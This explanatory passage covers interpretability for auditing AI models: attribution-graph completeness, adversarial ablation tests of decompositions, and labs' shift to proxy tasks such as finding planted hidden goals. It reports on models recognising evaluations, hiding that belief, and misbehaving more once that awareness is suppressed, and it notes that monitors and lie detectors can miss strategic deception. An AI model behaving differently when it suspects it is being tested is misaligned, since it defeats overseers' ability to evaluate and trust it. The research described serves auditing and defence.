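Instead of discarding what an explanation misses, researchers can keep it in the model and label it. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, published in 2025, does this with attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output on one particular prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, then adds back an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original's:

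original output = sum of transcoder features + error

The output on that prompt then matches the original model's, and the error terms appear in the graph as separate nodes. Researchers can see how much an error term influences later features, but not what it contains or how it arose.

A completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features and the prompt's tokens rather than error terms, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more. For example, if a feature receives influences with a total size of 10, and error terms contribute 2 of that total, its inputs are 80% complete. Each score covers a single prompt, so it doesn't dilute a rare behaviour as an average over ordinary text does. An auditor examining a dangerous response could see that a fifth of the input to a crucial feature is unexplained. But the graph for another prompt could be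 less complete.

Attribution graphs also leave out part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues, who built similar graphs from the weights of their small model, point out that nobody can calculate the output from such a graph without running the original model, because the graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them. Gradient-based estimates of influence can also be wrong. If an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its inputs has hardly any effect, so the estimate is close to zero even though removing an input might change the output a lot.

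### Worst-case tests

An explanation can score perfectly on the test text and still be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone makes up a separate piece of the weights for each passage in the dataset, chosen so that this piece alone reproduces the model's output on that passage. The explanation would recover 100% of the loss using only one piece per passage, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works, and it wouldn't apply to new text.

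Their defence is to test the decomposition by only partly removing the pieces that supposedly don't matter. A piece rated 0 on the current token may run at any strength between 0 and 1, while a piece rated 1 must stay at full strength. If the ratings are right, the output should be nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths. The made-up pieces fail this test because those that belong to other passages disrupt the output when they are partly active.

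Nobody can try every combination of strengths, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for damaging ones. An optimiser starts from some setting of the strengths and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original model. The researchers ran this search on 128 passages of 512 tokens, with settings shared across the passages so that they couldn't be fitted to each one separately.

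| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Weakening the low-rated pieces at random instead raised the loss by only 0.13 nats. The optimiser, which made only changes that the explanation allowed, therefore did roughly six times as much damage in 20 steps and about 300 times as much in 320 steps. A model that guesses evenly over the vocabulary can't have a divergence above 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the altered model was far worse than even guessing.

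For example, after the text "<u,v", the original model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55%. Removing the pieces that the researchers had identified in one attention layer's output lowers this to 1.5%, so the layer matters. But when the researchers ran only the highly rated pieces, removing the same attention pieces left the probability at almost 100%. An auditor relying on that test would have concluded that the layer was unnecessary. In the adversarial version of the test, the probability fell to 2%, correctly showing that the layer matters.

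The test also affects how simple an explanation appears. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that predicts the bracket in the ordinary test and found one with 14 pieces, but it failed completely under adversarial testing. For a closely related prediction, a graph selected with the adversarial test contained 162 pieces.

Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. Unused parts of a network still produce a little random interference, which normally cancels out, but an optimiser can make it add up. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each push the output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Switching off a random half typically moves the output by about 0.5, but switching off all the ones that push down moves it by 50. An explanation that had to account for this would need to list thousands of pieces that make no practical difference, and would be too long to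 understand.

They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring the explanation to hold for the ablations and texts that researchers would realistically use. They think their own decomposition should be substantially more robust than it is. Their suggestion works well for someone editing a model, who chooses the ablations, but is less reassuring for an auditor, who can't choose what a deployed model will encounter.

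The search also varies only the combination of pieces, on a fixed set of passages, so it can miss other texts on which the explanation fails. To find a hidden trigger, an auditor would also have to search over inputs, for instance for prompts on which the original and spliced models disagree most.

### What the laboratories now measure

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as loss recovered at a given sparsity, which they now consider a tactical mistake. They found the measure hard to interpret because they couldn't say what error would be low enough, or what a lower error meant for the uses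 of an SAE. A perfect score would be excellent but seemed unrealistic, and they saw no sign that the error would go away.

The DeepMind researchers now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a more important goal. In one such task, researchers give a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The DeepMind researchers think even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models should be judged by results on tasks instead of by approximation error. SAEs are still useful in this approach, mainly for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

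The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

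Performance on a task can also mislead, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

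One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training objective is again reconstruction, which doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. Evidence for their accuracy comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked these findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

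Goodfire, the company behind the adversarial tests, remains more optimistic about explaining models in full. In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons in large language models are already understandable without a learned dictionary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this important work but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

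For an auditor, 90% of poles is another average that leaves a remainder, and it counts neurons without regard to what they do. Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats, the rise is 0.058 nats, which could include a 10-nat failure on about one token in 170. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum contributor testingthewaters asks which texts these results came from and would like to see the same measurements on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.
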